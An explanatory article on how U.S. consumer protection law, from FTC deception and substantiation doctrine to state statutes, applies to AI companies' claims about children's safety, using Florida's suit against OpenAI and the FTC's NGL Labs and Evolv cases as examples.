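# Consumer protection enforcement against unsubstantiated AI safety claims

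## What do companies claim about chatbots and children, and which law governs the claims?

U.S. consumer protection law forbids businesses from misleading the people who buy or use their products. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal rule, and state attorneys general enforce state versions. Most of this law is decades older than chatbots, but it applies to advertising for nearly any product. Since 2025, officials have paid growing attention to what AI companies tell parents about children's safety on their chatbots.

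OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, advertised on LinkedIn that "always-on teen safety protections and additional parental controls are built into ChatGPT," according to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on digital advertising. On June 1, 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens with a picture of OpenAI's web page for parents, and the first numbered paragraph after it reads, in full, "Not so." The case is pending.

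Florida concedes that OpenAI "nominally created some" parental controls in September 2025, but objects that they do nothing for a family that has not linked a child's account to a parent's. So a good part of the dispute is about what a parent would take "always-on" to mean, and much of deceptive-practices law deals with questions like this.

### Five kinds of safety claim

Safety claims about chatbots come in five kinds: general, feature, process, numerical and mission. Sorting them is useful because an investigator would have to test each kind against different evidence.

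A general claim is that the product is safe, with little or no qualification. The Florida Attorney General quotes one from OpenAI: "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default." The sentence names no specific harm or measure of success, and "helps" weakens the claim. "By default" is more definite, since it suggests that parents need not do anything.

Feature claims describe something the product does. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* announced a "notification system to help parents know if something may be seriously wrong." Anyone with two accounts can start testing that claim. A separate help page, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, lists the conditions. Parents receive safety notifications "in limited situations," they cannot read the teenager's conversations, and either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time.

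Outsiders have much less evidence for checking a process claim, such as a claim that the company tested a model before release, because proving or refuting it requires the company's internal records. Florida accuses OpenAI of falsely representing that ChatGPT goes through "adequate safety testing." (The quoted words are the state's summary of what OpenAI conveyed.) According to PPC Land, Florida alleges that OpenAI cut months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o to about one week.

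A company might make a numerical claim, such as that an update reduces bad answers to teenagers by some percentage. Such a claim is easy to test if the company discloses what it counted, but otherwise easy to misread. Some numbers that companies publish when discussing safety don't measure safety. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reports that "nearly 9 in 10 teens" on ChatGPT use it in a given week for purposes such as learning or finding information. That figure tells a parent what teenagers do with the chatbot, but not how often it gives them dangerous answers.

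Companies also make mission statements, which describe what they value. "We prioritize teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom," OpenAI wrote in *Building towards age prediction* (2025). Mission statements are often the softest kind of claim, but "prioritize" describes how the company decides when its goals conflict, and internal emails could contradict it. One page can also mix several kinds of claim. When OpenAI launched a teenagers' version of its product in August 2026, it listed a commitment to "put teen safety first" and, a sentence later, promised "even stronger built-in protections" (OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens*). The commitment is a mission statement, while the promise is a comparative feature claim, which raises the question of what the protections are stronger than.

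### Section 5 and the three elements of deception

The federal rule is section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce" (U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*). Congress added the phrase in 1938 and left the FTC and the courts to work out what "deceptive" meant, case by case. The law has no exception for chatbots, as a group of privacy advocates and former federal enforcers wrote in EPIC's *How Existing Laws Apply to AI Chatbots for Kids and Teens* (2025): "There is no AI exemption in the law."

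In October 1983 the agency set out the principles behind its deception cases in a letter to Congress, over the dissent of two commissioners. Under the policy statement of the FTC (1983), deception has three elements:

1. a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead the consumer;
2. a consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances;
3. a point that is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does.

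"Likely" matters. The agency does not have to produce a parent who fell for the advertisement. Nor is intent one of the elements, so a company that sincerely believes its own marketing can still break the law. (An advertiser that makes a factual claim without a reasonable basis also deceives, on the theory that the claim implies there is one.)

Express claims are easy to interpret because the words state the meaning. Most of the difficulty is in implied claims, which are messages that reasonable consumers take from an advertisement even though no sentence states them. The FTC gives the old Listerine label as an example. On it, the manufacturer said that Listerine killed germs by the million, then immediately recommended it for colds and sore throats. Buyers would infer that Listerine worked against colds because it killed germs, and the agency held the company to that message. Sometimes the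 FTC can find the implied claim by looking at the whole advertisement. In other cases it needs outside evidence, such as expert opinion, surveys or copy tests, in which researchers show people the advertisement and ask what they understood.

The phrase "always-on teen safety protections" can naturally be read to mean that every teenager who opens ChatGPT gets the protections, but a user must first be identified, or estimated, to be a teenager. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) describes a teen version that depends on the age information OpenAI has for an account, and cautions that age prediction, OpenAI's method of estimating a user's age, still has limits. A fifteen-year-old misclassified as an adult presumably gets the adult product. OpenAI could answer that "always-on" means only that the protections stay on once the system has identified a user as a teenager.

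Both readings seem reasonable. When an advertisement conveys two meanings to reasonable consumers and one is false, the FTC holds the seller liable for the false one, even if only a significant minority of reasonable consumers read the advertisement that way. But a company is not liable for every silly misunderstanding. The FTC's example is the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

An advertiser usually cannot count on a help page to correct a misleading headline. In the FTC's view, many people read only the headline, fine print may not correct it, and a first contact made through deception can violate the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. But in *D.L. Blair*, a case about a contest promotion from the early 1970s, the agency accepted that the text cured a misleading headline because nobody could enter the contest without reading the text. OpenAI might argue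 something similar about parents who come across the limits while linking accounts. That argument would not cover parents who saw the advertisement, felt reassured and never linked accounts.

If a company aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC judges the claim from the position of an ordinary member of that group. It expects doctors to read a drug advertisement with a doctor's knowledge, and it recognizes that terminally ill people may be especially open to exaggerated claims of a cure. It has said that children lack the age and experience to suspect exaggeration. The FTC would therefore judge a LinkedIn advertisement about protecting teenagers by how an ordinary parent would understand it, and that parent may never have heard of age prediction. If the same sentence appeared on a screen aimed at thirteen-year-olds, the FTC would judge it by how an ordinary thirteen-year-old would understand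 it. How much skepticism to expect from a seventeen-year-old is less clear; the agency decides case by case whether a group counts as a special audience.

The FTC generally does not challenge puffery, which is praise too vague or exaggerated for ordinary consumers to take seriously. Context can turn puffery into a claim, however. One seller argued that calling a television antenna an "electronic miracle" was puffery. The argument failed because the rest of the advertisement made grand claims about the antenna's performance. Similarly, "Safety is core to our mission" might pass as puffery on a corporate history page, but printing it beside a list of protections for teenagers is riskier.

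Materiality should rarely be the main dispute. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety are material, though a company may offer evidence to rebut the presumption. In a 1972 case against Firestone, the FTC demanded "scrupulous accuracy" in advertising about safety.

A company might also point to the part of the 1983 statement where the agency said it would think hard before suing over products that are cheap, bought often, and easy for buyers to judge, since a seller who wants repeat customers has little reason to lie about them. Chatbots are cheap or free and people use them daily, but parents can't easily judge them because they don't see the conversations, even with linked accounts. The desire for repeat customers therefore does less to keep a company's claims honest.

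### Silence, and the separate test for unfairness

A company can also deceive by leaving something out, though the FTC says many omissions are lawful even when the missing information would have helped consumers. An omission becomes deceptive when it turns what the company did say, or what consumers reasonably expect, into a half-truth. Florida alleges that OpenAI did this by withholding risks of self-harm and addiction while promoting ChatGPT as safe for teenagers.

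By offering a product for sale, a seller implicitly claims that it is fit for the purpose for which it is sold, even if the seller says nothing else about it. This implied claim is the closest deception law comes to a rule about the product itself. How far it extends to a general-purpose chatbot is unclear. If a company markets its chatbot for homework and a lonely child uses it as a confidant, the company has a decent argument that it never sold the chatbot for that purpose.

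Section 5 also prohibits unfair practices, even when a company has made no statement. The FTC's Policy Statement on Unfairness requires a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Likely injury counts as well as actual injury, according to the FTC's advertising guidance.

For chatbots and children, the hard questions are whether the benefits outweigh the injury and whether consumers could reasonably have avoided it. Nobody disputes that a teenager's suicide is a substantial injury, though the parties may dispute whether a chatbot caused it. On benefits, OpenAI compares keeping teenagers off AI until adulthood to keeping an earlier generation off the internet. It can also argue that parents could have used the controls available to them. The Florida Attorney General replies that people cannot avoid dangers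 that the company makes no effort to tell them about. OpenAI's safety advertising probably hurts its case on this point, because a parent who believes that protections are always on has little reason to take precautions.

In a 2003 speech, an FTC official said the agency had abused its unfairness authority, then almost entirely avoided it through the 1990s, and had since returned to it for serious harms that it could not treat as deception "without twisting the meaning of deception." One older use looks relevant to chatbots, because parents choosing among them are in much the same position as home insulation buyers once were. Those buyers had no standard measure for comparing products, so the agency prescribed a test and made sellers disclose the result in their advertising. It based the general duty to disclose on unfairness, because buyers without a common measure could not reasonably avoid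 a bad choice.

### State laws, and who can get money

Every state also has a consumer protection law. The FTC encouraged states to pass them because it could not police the whole economy alone. Some legislatures copied the broad wording of section 5, some listed forbidden practices, and some covered deception but not always unfairness. Where the law covers only deception, an attorney general suing over a chatbot has to find something misleading that the company said or left out. Attorneys general are the main enforcers, but many of the statutes also let consumers sue for damages, which the FTC Act does not.

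State officials are acting without waiting for AI-specific legislation. Lawyers at Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) observe that attorneys general are using the statutes they know best and looking especially hard at AI products marketed as substitutes for licensed professionals. A chatbot that a company promotes as a therapist would fit that description.

Florida's statute has a test for deception that matches the FTC's almost word for word. Its test for unfairness is looser, at least in the version that the Florida Attorney General quotes first. Under that version, a practice is unfair if it goes against settled public policy and is also either morally objectionable, in any of several ways, or seriously harmful to consumers. The state can ask for an injunction (a court order to stop). It is also asking for restitution (money back to consumers), disgorgement (surrender of the profits) and civil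 penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation. A violation counts as willful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

The size of such a penalty depends almost entirely on how a court counts violations. At up to $10,000 per violation, the maximum penalty is $100,000 if the court counts each of ten advertisements as a violation, and $100 million if it counts each of 10,000 accounts.

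The FTC is in a much weaker position the first time it catches a company in a deception. Section 5 carries no civil penalty for a first violation unless the company has broken a rule or an existing order, as Faegre Drinker's *FTC Revives Penalty Offense Authority to Issue Notices Concerning Endorsements* (2021) explains. For decades the agency worked around this by suing in federal court under section 13(b) and asking for restitution along with an injunction. The U.S. Supreme Court ended restitution under that section in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), unanimously reversing a lower court's order that Scott Tucker, who ran payday-lending companies, pay $1.27 billion. The justices reasoned that section 13(b) mentions only injunctions, not money, and that Congress had provided for money elsewhere in the Act, with conditions.

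To meet those conditions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the FTC must first win an administrative case and obtain a final order to cease and desist. It must then bring a second case in federal court, within three years of the violation, and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent." Proving this is much harder than showing that an advertisement was likely to mislead. A company that oversold its safeguards out of optimism might well lose the administrative case without having to pay anything.

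The FTC can, however, seek money when a company violates an earlier order, including a consent order (a settlement that binds the company for years), or breaks certain rules. It can also seek money under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, but that act covers the personal data of children under 13, and a false promise of safety does not violate it. Finally, the FTC can seek penalties from a company that knew its conduct was unlawful if the agency had already condemned the same conduct in a written decision. A consent order doesn't count as such a decision, so a settlement with one chatbot company would not expose the next one to penalties.

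For chatbots, the lack of penalties probably matters more than the lack of restitution. Tucker's borrowers had paid money that a court could return. Many teenagers use ChatGPT free, so there may be little to refund, but a penalty per violation doesn't depend on what anyone paid. In a first case over a safety claim, the FTC can mostly hope for an order that exposes the company to penalties for a second offense, while a state like Florida can seek penalties immediately.

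Deception law governs what a company says about its product, and it does not by itself require the product to be safe. A company that sells a risky chatbot and describes the risks accurately has not deceived anyone. To challenge how a chatbot was built or released, a state needs other legal claims. Of the ten counts in Florida's suit against OpenAI, one is for deceptive practices under the consumer statute and one is for fraudulent misrepresentation. Most of the others, including unfairness, negligence and defective design, concern how OpenAI built and released ChatGPT. If Florida won on deception alone and the court ordered OpenAI to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, OpenAI could comply either by improving the protections or by removing the claims about them.

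## When does a safety claim lack enough evidence?

The FTC can challenge a safety claim by showing either that the claim is untrue (the falsity theory) or that the company lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim (the reasonable-basis theory). Under the reasonable-basis theory, the company loses even if the claim later proves true.

The tire maker Firestone lost on both theories in one case over two advertisements from the late 1960s. The case is probably the closest older precedent for a company that calls its product safe.

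A Firestone advertisement headed "The Safe Tire" told buyers that any Firestone tire, at any price, was safe. Firestone conceded that even the best manufacturing and inspection could not guarantee a tire without defects. It argued that it had only promised to do everything humanly possible, and most people in its own survey did not read the advertisement as a guarantee of absolute safety. But 15.3% of the tire buyers surveyed thought it meant that every tire was absolutely safe or had no defects. In *Firestone Tire & Rubber Company v. Federal Trade Commission*, Judge Edwards (1973) thought that misleading 15% of buyers, or even 10%, was enough to uphold the FTC's finding of deception. The FTC's order barred the phrase and required Firestone to disclose, next to any future safety claim, that a tire's safety depends on things like inflation, load and wear.

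In the other advertisement, Firestone claimed that its Wide Oval tire would "stop 25% quicker." In the company's ten test runs, all on a single day at 15 miles an hour on wet, smooth concrete, the Wide Oval stopped in an average of 53.2 feet, 29.8% less than the 75.8 feet for a narrower Firestone tire. The FTC objected that results from one surface could not support a claim about roads in general, though it did not fault the test itself. Its expert described using five surfaces and about 65 sets of tires to develop a traction test. Edwards was "by no means sure" that the claim was wrong, but he wrote that this "is not our question," and Firestone lost.

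A chatbot company that tested its safeguards only in short conversations in English would have a poor basis for claiming that they protect teenagers generally.

The choice of theory changes what a regulator has to investigate. To prove a chatbot claim false, officials must find out how the product behaves, by testing it, getting the company's records, or obtaining an admission like Firestone's. That evidence can date from any time. In a reasonable-basis case, officials ask what evidence the company had before the advertisement ran and whether it was good enough. They don't have to determine whether the chatbot is safe, which is a big advantage when nobody outside the company can measure that well.

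### How the FTC came to require evidence in advance

The FTC was already moving toward requiring advertisers to check safety claims before making them in 1963, when it decided a case about a swimming aid worn under a bathing suit. The seller called the device "invisible" and said it made the wearer "unsinkable." The FTC treated "invisible" as obvious exaggeration but found "unsinkable" deceptive. It added that it was inclined to think an advertiser should make reasonable inquiries before making any claim that could lead to injury if false.

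The general rule came from a 1972 case against the drug company Pfizer over a sunburn product called Un-Burn. Pfizer advertised on television that Un-Burn "anesthetizes nerves" and "relieves pain fast." According to *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a 1973 note in the Duke Law Journal, Pfizer had tested whether the product was safe for people but not whether it relieved their pain. Its efficacy tests involved injecting an ingredient into guinea pigs, although people rub Un-Burn on their skin. Pfizer also pointed out that doctors had used the ingredients on sunburn for at least fifty years.

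In its case against Pfizer, the FTC held that a positive product claim without a reasonable basis was unfair, whether or not the claim was true. It argued on economic grounds that buyers who rely on an untested claim bear the risk that the product won't work, and that the manufacturer should bear that risk instead by checking the claim first. Unsupported claims also take customers from competitors who sell on price or quality. The FTC did not require laboratory tests for every claim, because medical literature or informed expert judgment might be enough in some cases. It dismissed the complaint, and one commissioner dissented because the dismissal kept the new rule out of court for the time being.

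Cas Hobbs, a lawyer who helped draft the opinion, recalled that it shifted the burden of proof in false advertising cases "in a major and lasting way." The Duke note describes a narrower shift, in the burden of coming forward with evidence, which seems more accurate. The company has to produce its evidence, but the FTC still has to show why it falls short.

The note also objected that Congress had expected the FTC to judge advertisements by whether they were true. Senator Wheeler, one of the law's sponsors, had said during the debates that the agency could ordinarily do nothing about a manufacturer who honestly believed his rayon was the best in the world. The note's more practical objection was that an advertiser could weigh all of the FTC's criteria in good faith and the agency could still reach the opposite conclusion.

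In 1984 the FTC restated the rule in a policy statement and tied it to deception as well as unfairness, on the theory that a factual claim implies the advertiser has a reasonable basis for it. The D.C. Circuit upheld that theory in *Thompson Medical Appeal 791 F.2d 189*, a 1986 case about a rub for arthritis pain.

The 1984 statement also covers implied claims. The FTC recognizes that companies rarely have evidence for claims they didn't realize they were making, but it expects them to identify the reasonable interpretations of their ads and have evidence for them.

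Evidence that a company gathers after it makes the claim has only limited uses. The FTC may consider it when deciding whether a case is worth bringing, when judging whether an apparent gap in the earlier evidence matters, and when deciding how broad an order should be. Suppose a company advertises a protection for teenagers in June and first tests it in November. Good results might persuade the FTC to drop the matter, but they would not be a defense. (In a falsity case the November results would count like any other evidence.)

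In the statement, the FTC also said that it would ask companies for evidence privately and individually, because its public, industry-wide requests had cost a lot and achieved little. Parents will therefore rarely learn what evidence a chatbot company had unless the agency brings a case. The statement adds that approval from an industry self-regulation group does not automatically protect a company, so the FTC could still challenge safety claims about a chatbot that carries a safety seal.

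### The Pfizer factors

How much evidence makes a reasonable basis? The FTC decides case by case, using six considerations that lawyers call the Pfizer factors:

1. The type of claim. A safety claim needs more support than a claim that could only cost the buyer a few dollars.
2. The product. For some potentially hazardous products, only scientific or medical tests will do.
3. The consequences of a false claim. The worse the harm, the more evidence the FTC expects.
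4. The benefits of a truthful claim. If the standard is too high, consumers lose useful information.
5. The cost of developing the evidence. Cheap tests are harder to excuse skipping.
6. The amount of evidence that experts in the field think is reasonable.

The 1972 list of factors was slightly different. It included how heavily consumers would probably rely on the claim, but not expert opinion, which was added later. No formula combines the factors, so two sensible people can apply them to the same advertisement and disagree.

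### Claims that include their own level of proof

The factors determine how much evidence a company needs when it makes no statement about its evidence. If the company writes "tests show," it needs tests that show what it says they do. That phrase is a claim about the evidence, separate from the claim about the product, and it can be false even if the product works.

Lawyers call a claim about the evidence behind a product an establishment claim. A company that names a specific kind of evidence must have that kind. A company that uses a looser phrase such as "medically proven," or pictures that suggest scientific backing, must have enough evidence to satisfy the relevant scientific community. If a chatbot company advertised that "independent tests" show its product refuses to give teenagers instructions for self-harm, even very good in-house tests would not be enough.

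A company can also imply testing without mentioning it. In the Firestone case, the court thought a percentage comparison naturally suggested scientific tests. A chatbot company that advertises a percentage drop in unsafe answers would probably imply the same thing.

The FTC usually requires "competent and reliable scientific evidence" for claims about health and safety (Arnold & Porter, 2011). *Ingredient Testing for Food and Supplement Advertising Claims* (Antitrust Health Care Chronicle, 2010) reproduces the traditional definition, which covers tests, research and other evidence based on professional expertise. Qualified people must do the work and evaluate it objectively, using "procedures generally accepted in the profession to yield accurate and reliable results." The FTC has used similar language for AI products. Its 2025 settlement with Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written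 text, requires the company to have competent and reliable evidence whenever it makes a claim about effectiveness, according to *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims* (Law360, 2025).

The definition doesn't require any particular kind of study. But for health claims the FTC now generally expects randomized, controlled trials on people, according to Cooley's *FTC Revises Health Products Compliance Guidance* (2023). In these trials, researchers randomly assign people to get the product or not, so that the groups should otherwise be alike. Industry lawyers at Kelley Drye objected in *Misguided* that the FTC was applying a standard meant for drugs to other products, and narrowing a definition that used to be flexible.

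It is unclear how much of this applies to chatbots. A claim that a chatbot lowers teenagers' risk of suicide would surely be a health claim, but a claim that it blocks sexual role-play with minors looks more like an ordinary description of a feature, which someone could check without a clinical trial. "Safe for teens" could include both of these claims and several others.

### POM Wonderful and the limit on what the FTC can demand

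The leading modern case on how much evidence the FTC can require involved POM Wonderful, which sells pomegranate juice. By 2010 the company, its owners and an affiliate had spent more than $35 million on over a hundred studies, but the problem was mostly how POM described the results.

In one study of patients with narrowed neck arteries, ten drank POM's juice for a year and nine did not. The researchers reported that a measure of plaque fell by "up to 30%" in the juice drinkers and rose by 9% in the others. Two later trials, with 73 and 289 patients, found no significant overall difference between juice and placebo on that measure. POM kept advertising the 30% figure for years without mentioning those trials. In promoting a study of erectile dysfunction, it cited a one-question survey whose result narrowly missed statistical significance and left out a validated fifteen-question test. On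 that test, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large nearly three times in four.

The FTC found 36 of POM's advertisements and promotional items misleading. It decided that POM needed at least one randomized, controlled trial for its claims, because the company had told people that the juice treated or prevented specific diseases, and experts testified that they would want such a trial before accepting cause and effect. For the future the FTC went further and barred POM from making any disease claim without two such trials. (For general claims about health benefits, the order required competent and reliable scientific evidence but no trials.)

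On appeal, *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC* (Srinivasan, 2015) upheld nearly all of the FTC's decision. The First Amendment did not bar holding POM liable, because it does not protect misleading advertisements. The court also upheld the one-trial requirement for future disease claims, since the FTC had found the past claims deceptive for lacking that kind of evidence.

The court rejected the FTC's rule that every disease claim needed two trials. Restrictions on commercial speech must reasonably fit the government's purpose, and the FTC had explained the rule in only five sentences. Its own experts had testified that two trials were necessary for the heart claims, but that one could be enough for prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. Under the rule, even if POM had run one large, excellent trial that convinced every expert in the field, it could not have told consumers the result without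 calling the evidence inconclusive. The court thought this could keep useful and truthful information from the public. It did not rule out a two-trial requirement in another case with a better justification.

POM had also complained that trials were too expensive. Srinivasan answered that a company unable to afford the evidence can make a smaller claim and disclose the limits of its research. Weak qualifiers don't adequately disclose those limits. POM had called some results "promising" or "preliminary," and the FTC concluded that readers would still think the juice worked.

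A regulator writing an order against a chatbot company would therefore have to match the evidence it demands to the particular claim. A rule barring companies from mentioning teen safety without two clinical trials would probably fail. The POM case is less helpful to a company that publishes its favorable safety evaluations and withholds the unfavorable ones, because the order requires POM to judge its evidence in light of all the relevant research, including unfavorable results.

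### How far the states follow, and a comparison with Europe

A state attorney general can use the reasonable-basis theory only as far as state law allows, and the states differ quite a lot.

Iowa's consumer fraud statute sets the clearest standard. It treats a claim that a product has certain performance characteristics, uses or benefits as deceptive advertising if the advertiser had no reasonable basis for the claim when making it. The advertiser must show that it had one, which gives Iowa's attorney general an advantage over the FTC.

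Florida and Texas law support a similar rule indirectly. Florida's statute requires courts to give "great weight" to how the FTC and the federal courts interpret section 5. In Texas, courts must follow those interpretations as far as possible in suits by the attorney general. Neither statute expressly states the reasonable-basis rule, but both give the state a good argument for it. Consumers suing on their own in Texas have a harder task in deception cases, because they must generally identify a practice on a statutory list and show that they relied on it.

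Kentucky's statute bans "unfair, false, misleading, or deceptive" practices and defines unfair as unconscionable. It has no substantiation rule and no instruction to follow the FTC. Kentucky's attorney general could still ask a court to adopt the federal theory, arguing that an unsupported claim misleads people about the evidence behind it, but proving the claim itself false or misleading would be safer.

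In California, public officials can demand evidence for an advertising claim, but private plaintiffs can't. Section 17508 of the state's Business and Professions Code lets the attorney general and certain other officials send an advertiser a written request for the evidence behind a factual claim, up to a year after the claim last ran. If the response is inadequate, they can go to court to have the claim stopped or changed, and they can tell the public what is wrong with it. In *National Council Against Health Fraud v. King Bio Pharmaceuticals* (2003), an advocacy group sued a seller of homeopathic remedies and asked the court to make the company prove that they worked. The California Court of Appeal refused. It reasoned that the legislature had given only public officials the power to demand evidence, partly to protect advertisers from harassment, so private plaintiffs must prove that a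 claim is false or misleading. A California parent who sues over a "safe for teens" claim would therefore need evidence about how the chatbot behaves, while the attorney general could start by requesting the company's evidence.

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is close to Iowa's rule. Under article 12, member states must let their courts or authorities require a trader to prove that a factual claim is accurate, where that seems appropriate. If the trader provides too little evidence or none, the court or authority may treat the claim as inaccurate. American federal law instead treats the lack of evidence as a violation in itself.

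### Applying the factors to one sentence

Consider the sentence that Florida quotes from OpenAI, "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default." OpenAI mentions no tests in it, so the Pfizer factors would set the standard. (OpenAI could argue that the sentence is too vague to need evidence at all. Assume for now that a court disagrees.)

The evidence needed also depends on what OpenAI's sentence means. It could mean only that ChatGPT has some protections on by default and that they reduce some risks, or it could mean that a teenager will be safe from serious harm even if their parents change no settings. Firestone lost on the stronger reading of "safe," but the word "helps" supports a weaker reading of OpenAI's claim.

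This type of claim calls for more evidence because it concerns safety and because parents can't check it themselves, just as tire buyers couldn't check stopping distances. But the sentence is much less specific than "stop 25% quicker," so it is harder to name the test that OpenAI should have run.

**Product.** Courts and regulators have long dealt with products that can hurt people, such as tires and painkillers. The parties dispute whether a general-purpose chatbot belongs in this category, and most conversations with one are harmless. Chatbots also change often. If a company replaces the underlying model, its old tests may describe a product it no longer offers. How much retesting the law would require is unclear, because earlier cases involved products such as juice, which don't get software updates.

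**Consequences of a false claim.** This factor is the least favorable to OpenAI. A parent who believes the claim may supervise less, and the possible harms include suicide. OpenAI could respond that such outcomes are rare among its users and that a chatbot may not have caused them. But the FTC considers what could happen if the claim is false, and the comparison with the unsinkable swimming aid works against OpenAI.

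**Benefits of a truthful claim.** If the protections work, parents should hear about them so that they can choose a safer product and companies have a reason to compete on safety. This is the best argument against setting the standard very high, and the court in POM Wonderful took that kind of argument seriously.

**Cost of the evidence.** Some tests would cost a company like OpenAI little. It can open test accounts with teenage ages, keep the default settings and see how the chatbot answers dangerous questions. It can also measure how often its age prediction mistakes teenagers for adults, which matters a great deal when the claim includes the words "by default." A company that made the claim without doing either would have little excuse.

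Measuring whether the protections prevent harm is much harder. Suppose one teenage user in 10,000 comes to serious harm in a year and the protections cut that rate in half. A standard trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need roughly 470,000 teenagers in each group. OpenAI might have enough users for this, but it would have to withhold the protections from half the teenagers in the trial. It would have a far better ethical objection to a trial than POM, which lost on that argument because going without pomegranate juice doesn't harm anyone.

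The most uncertain factor is what experts consider reasonable. In the POM case, cardiologists and urologists could testify about the settled practices of their fields, but no single profession has settled how to test a chatbot's safety for teenagers. A psychiatrist might want to know what happens to teenagers who use it, while a machine-learning researcher might be satisfied with error rates on thousands of simulated conversations. When experts disagree, the FTC has an advantage in its own administrative proceedings because appeals courts defer to its choice between them. POM lost partly for that reason. Florida sued in court, so it would have to persuade the court that its experts are right.

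Recent tests of the default settings on teenage accounts, together with decent figures for age prediction, would probably be a reasonable basis for the claim on the modest reading. They would not support the stronger reading, because they measure what the chatbot says to teenagers, not what happens to them afterward.

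## How has the law been applied to claims about AI products?

Most of the cases against chatbot companies are still pending, so the best guide to how regulators treat AI safety claims is a handful of settlements over other products. The closest of these involved a messaging app for teenagers.

### NGL Labs

Users of the NGL app (short for "not gonna lie") posted a link on Instagram or Snapchat with a prompt such as "Share an opinion that'll get you cancelled," and anyone who followed the link could reply anonymously. NGL Labs, which ran the app, called it a "safe space for teens" and claimed to use "world class AI content moderation" to "filter out harmful language and bullying." The company also said its system could interpret emojis.

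In July 2024 the FTC and the Los Angeles District Attorney sued NGL Labs and its founders, Raj Vir and Joao Figueiredo, who settled at once without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2024) cites a news outlet's test in which the app's filter let through "You're fat," "Everyone hates you," "You're a loser" and "You're ugly." Another outlet found that the app did not block threats containing a knife emoji. Parents had also complained, and in early 2023 an assistant principal in New York told the company that students were using the app to send threats and sexually explicit messages. The founders allegedly read several of the news reports and kept making their claim about the filter.

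The FTC's complaint against NGL gives no error rate and describes no test by the agency itself. The agency hardly needed a test, because NGL had promised to filter out bullying and its filter missed the most obvious insults.

The FTC alleged that NGL's claim about its filter was false, not that NGL lacked evidence for it. But in a blog post about the case, the FTC warned that claims about AI "aren't puffery" and need substantiation like any other objective claim.

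The complaint mentions "safe space for teens" only in its background facts, and no count charges it as a deceptive claim. The FTC instead challenged the claim it could disprove with four insults, although "safe space for teens" is the claim that most resembles chatbot advertising. The case therefore doesn't settle whether a general promise of safety for teenagers is a factual claim or puffery.

The filter was a fairly small part of the lawsuit. According to the complaint, fewer than 1,000 people downloaded the app in its first six months, so NGL began sending users computer-generated messages that seemed to come from friends. One read "I know what you did." The app then offered to reveal the sender for as much as $9.99 a week, but subscribers got only hints, such as the type of phone. NGL's product lead texted "Lol suckers" to the founders after a customer complained about this.

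NGL and its founders agreed to pay $4.5 million to the FTC and a $500,000 civil penalty to the district attorney. The FTC usually can't get money for a first deception, but it could here because it also accused NGL of breaking a federal law on subscription billing and the children's privacy rule. Fairplay (2024), a children's advocacy group that had complained to the FTC about NGL, described the $4.5 million as money for customers NGL had unlawfully charged. So the false claim about the filter probably cost the company little at the federal level. The district attorney's penalty is a better precedent because his false-advertising count included the filter.

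The FTC also brought an unfairness count, alleging that NGL had marketed the app to children and teenagers while knowing that anonymous messaging apps cause them substantial injury. The FTC quoted internal messages in which Figueiredo suggested recruiting "popular girls" through high school cheerleading pages. The founders had also shared articles about bullying on earlier anonymous messaging apps. In March 2022, while NGL was recruiting students, Snapchat announced a ban on all such apps because it had concluded that safeguards could not reduce the risk to an acceptable level. NGL later received complaints from users who said the app had driven them or their friends toward suicide, and allegedly changed nothing.

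All five FTC commissioners voted for the case, but two had reservations about this count. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, called it a "novel theory." He accepted it because NGL itself had sent distressing fake messages to minors to sell subscriptions, but disagreed that section 5 forbids marketing any anonymous messaging app to teenagers. He thought such a ban would raise grave First Amendment problems and be bad policy, since some teenagers will only ask for help anonymously. Ferguson later became the FTC's chairman, so his narrower reading probably matters more than the complaint's wording.

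The FTC announced that it was banning NGL from offering its app to anyone under 18. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2024) requires the company and its founders to ask users of any anonymous messaging app they offer for their month and year of birth, in a way that doesn't default to an adult age or encourage lying. They must turn away anyone who gives an age under 18, and they may not market such apps to minors. The order doesn't require them to check identification or estimate anyone's age, so minors can still get in by entering a false birth date.

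The order also prohibits NGL from misrepresenting what any AI technology can do and from falsely claiming that moderation or AI will filter out cyberbullying "completely or mostly." If the order had covered only "completely," NGL could have kept nearly the same claim by adding "mostly." The order does not expressly require NGL to have evidence before making a claim about AI, but the FTC added that requirement in its next case about children's safety.

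### Evolv and the claim of independent testing

In November 2024, the FTC sued Evolv Technologies, which sells walk-through security scanners then used in over 800 American schools. The scanners use electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of concealed objects, and Evolv advertised that its AI could tell weapons from harmless belongings. According to the FTC, the company claimed that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items, and cut labor costs by 70% compared with metal detectors.

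The FTC alleged that in October 2022 a scanner missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. School officials increased the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. The scanners also flagged laptops, binders and water bottles. In its complaint, as quoted by EFF, a digital rights group, the FTC called the difference between "weapons detection" and metal detection "solely a marketing distinction," because the scanners detect only metal.

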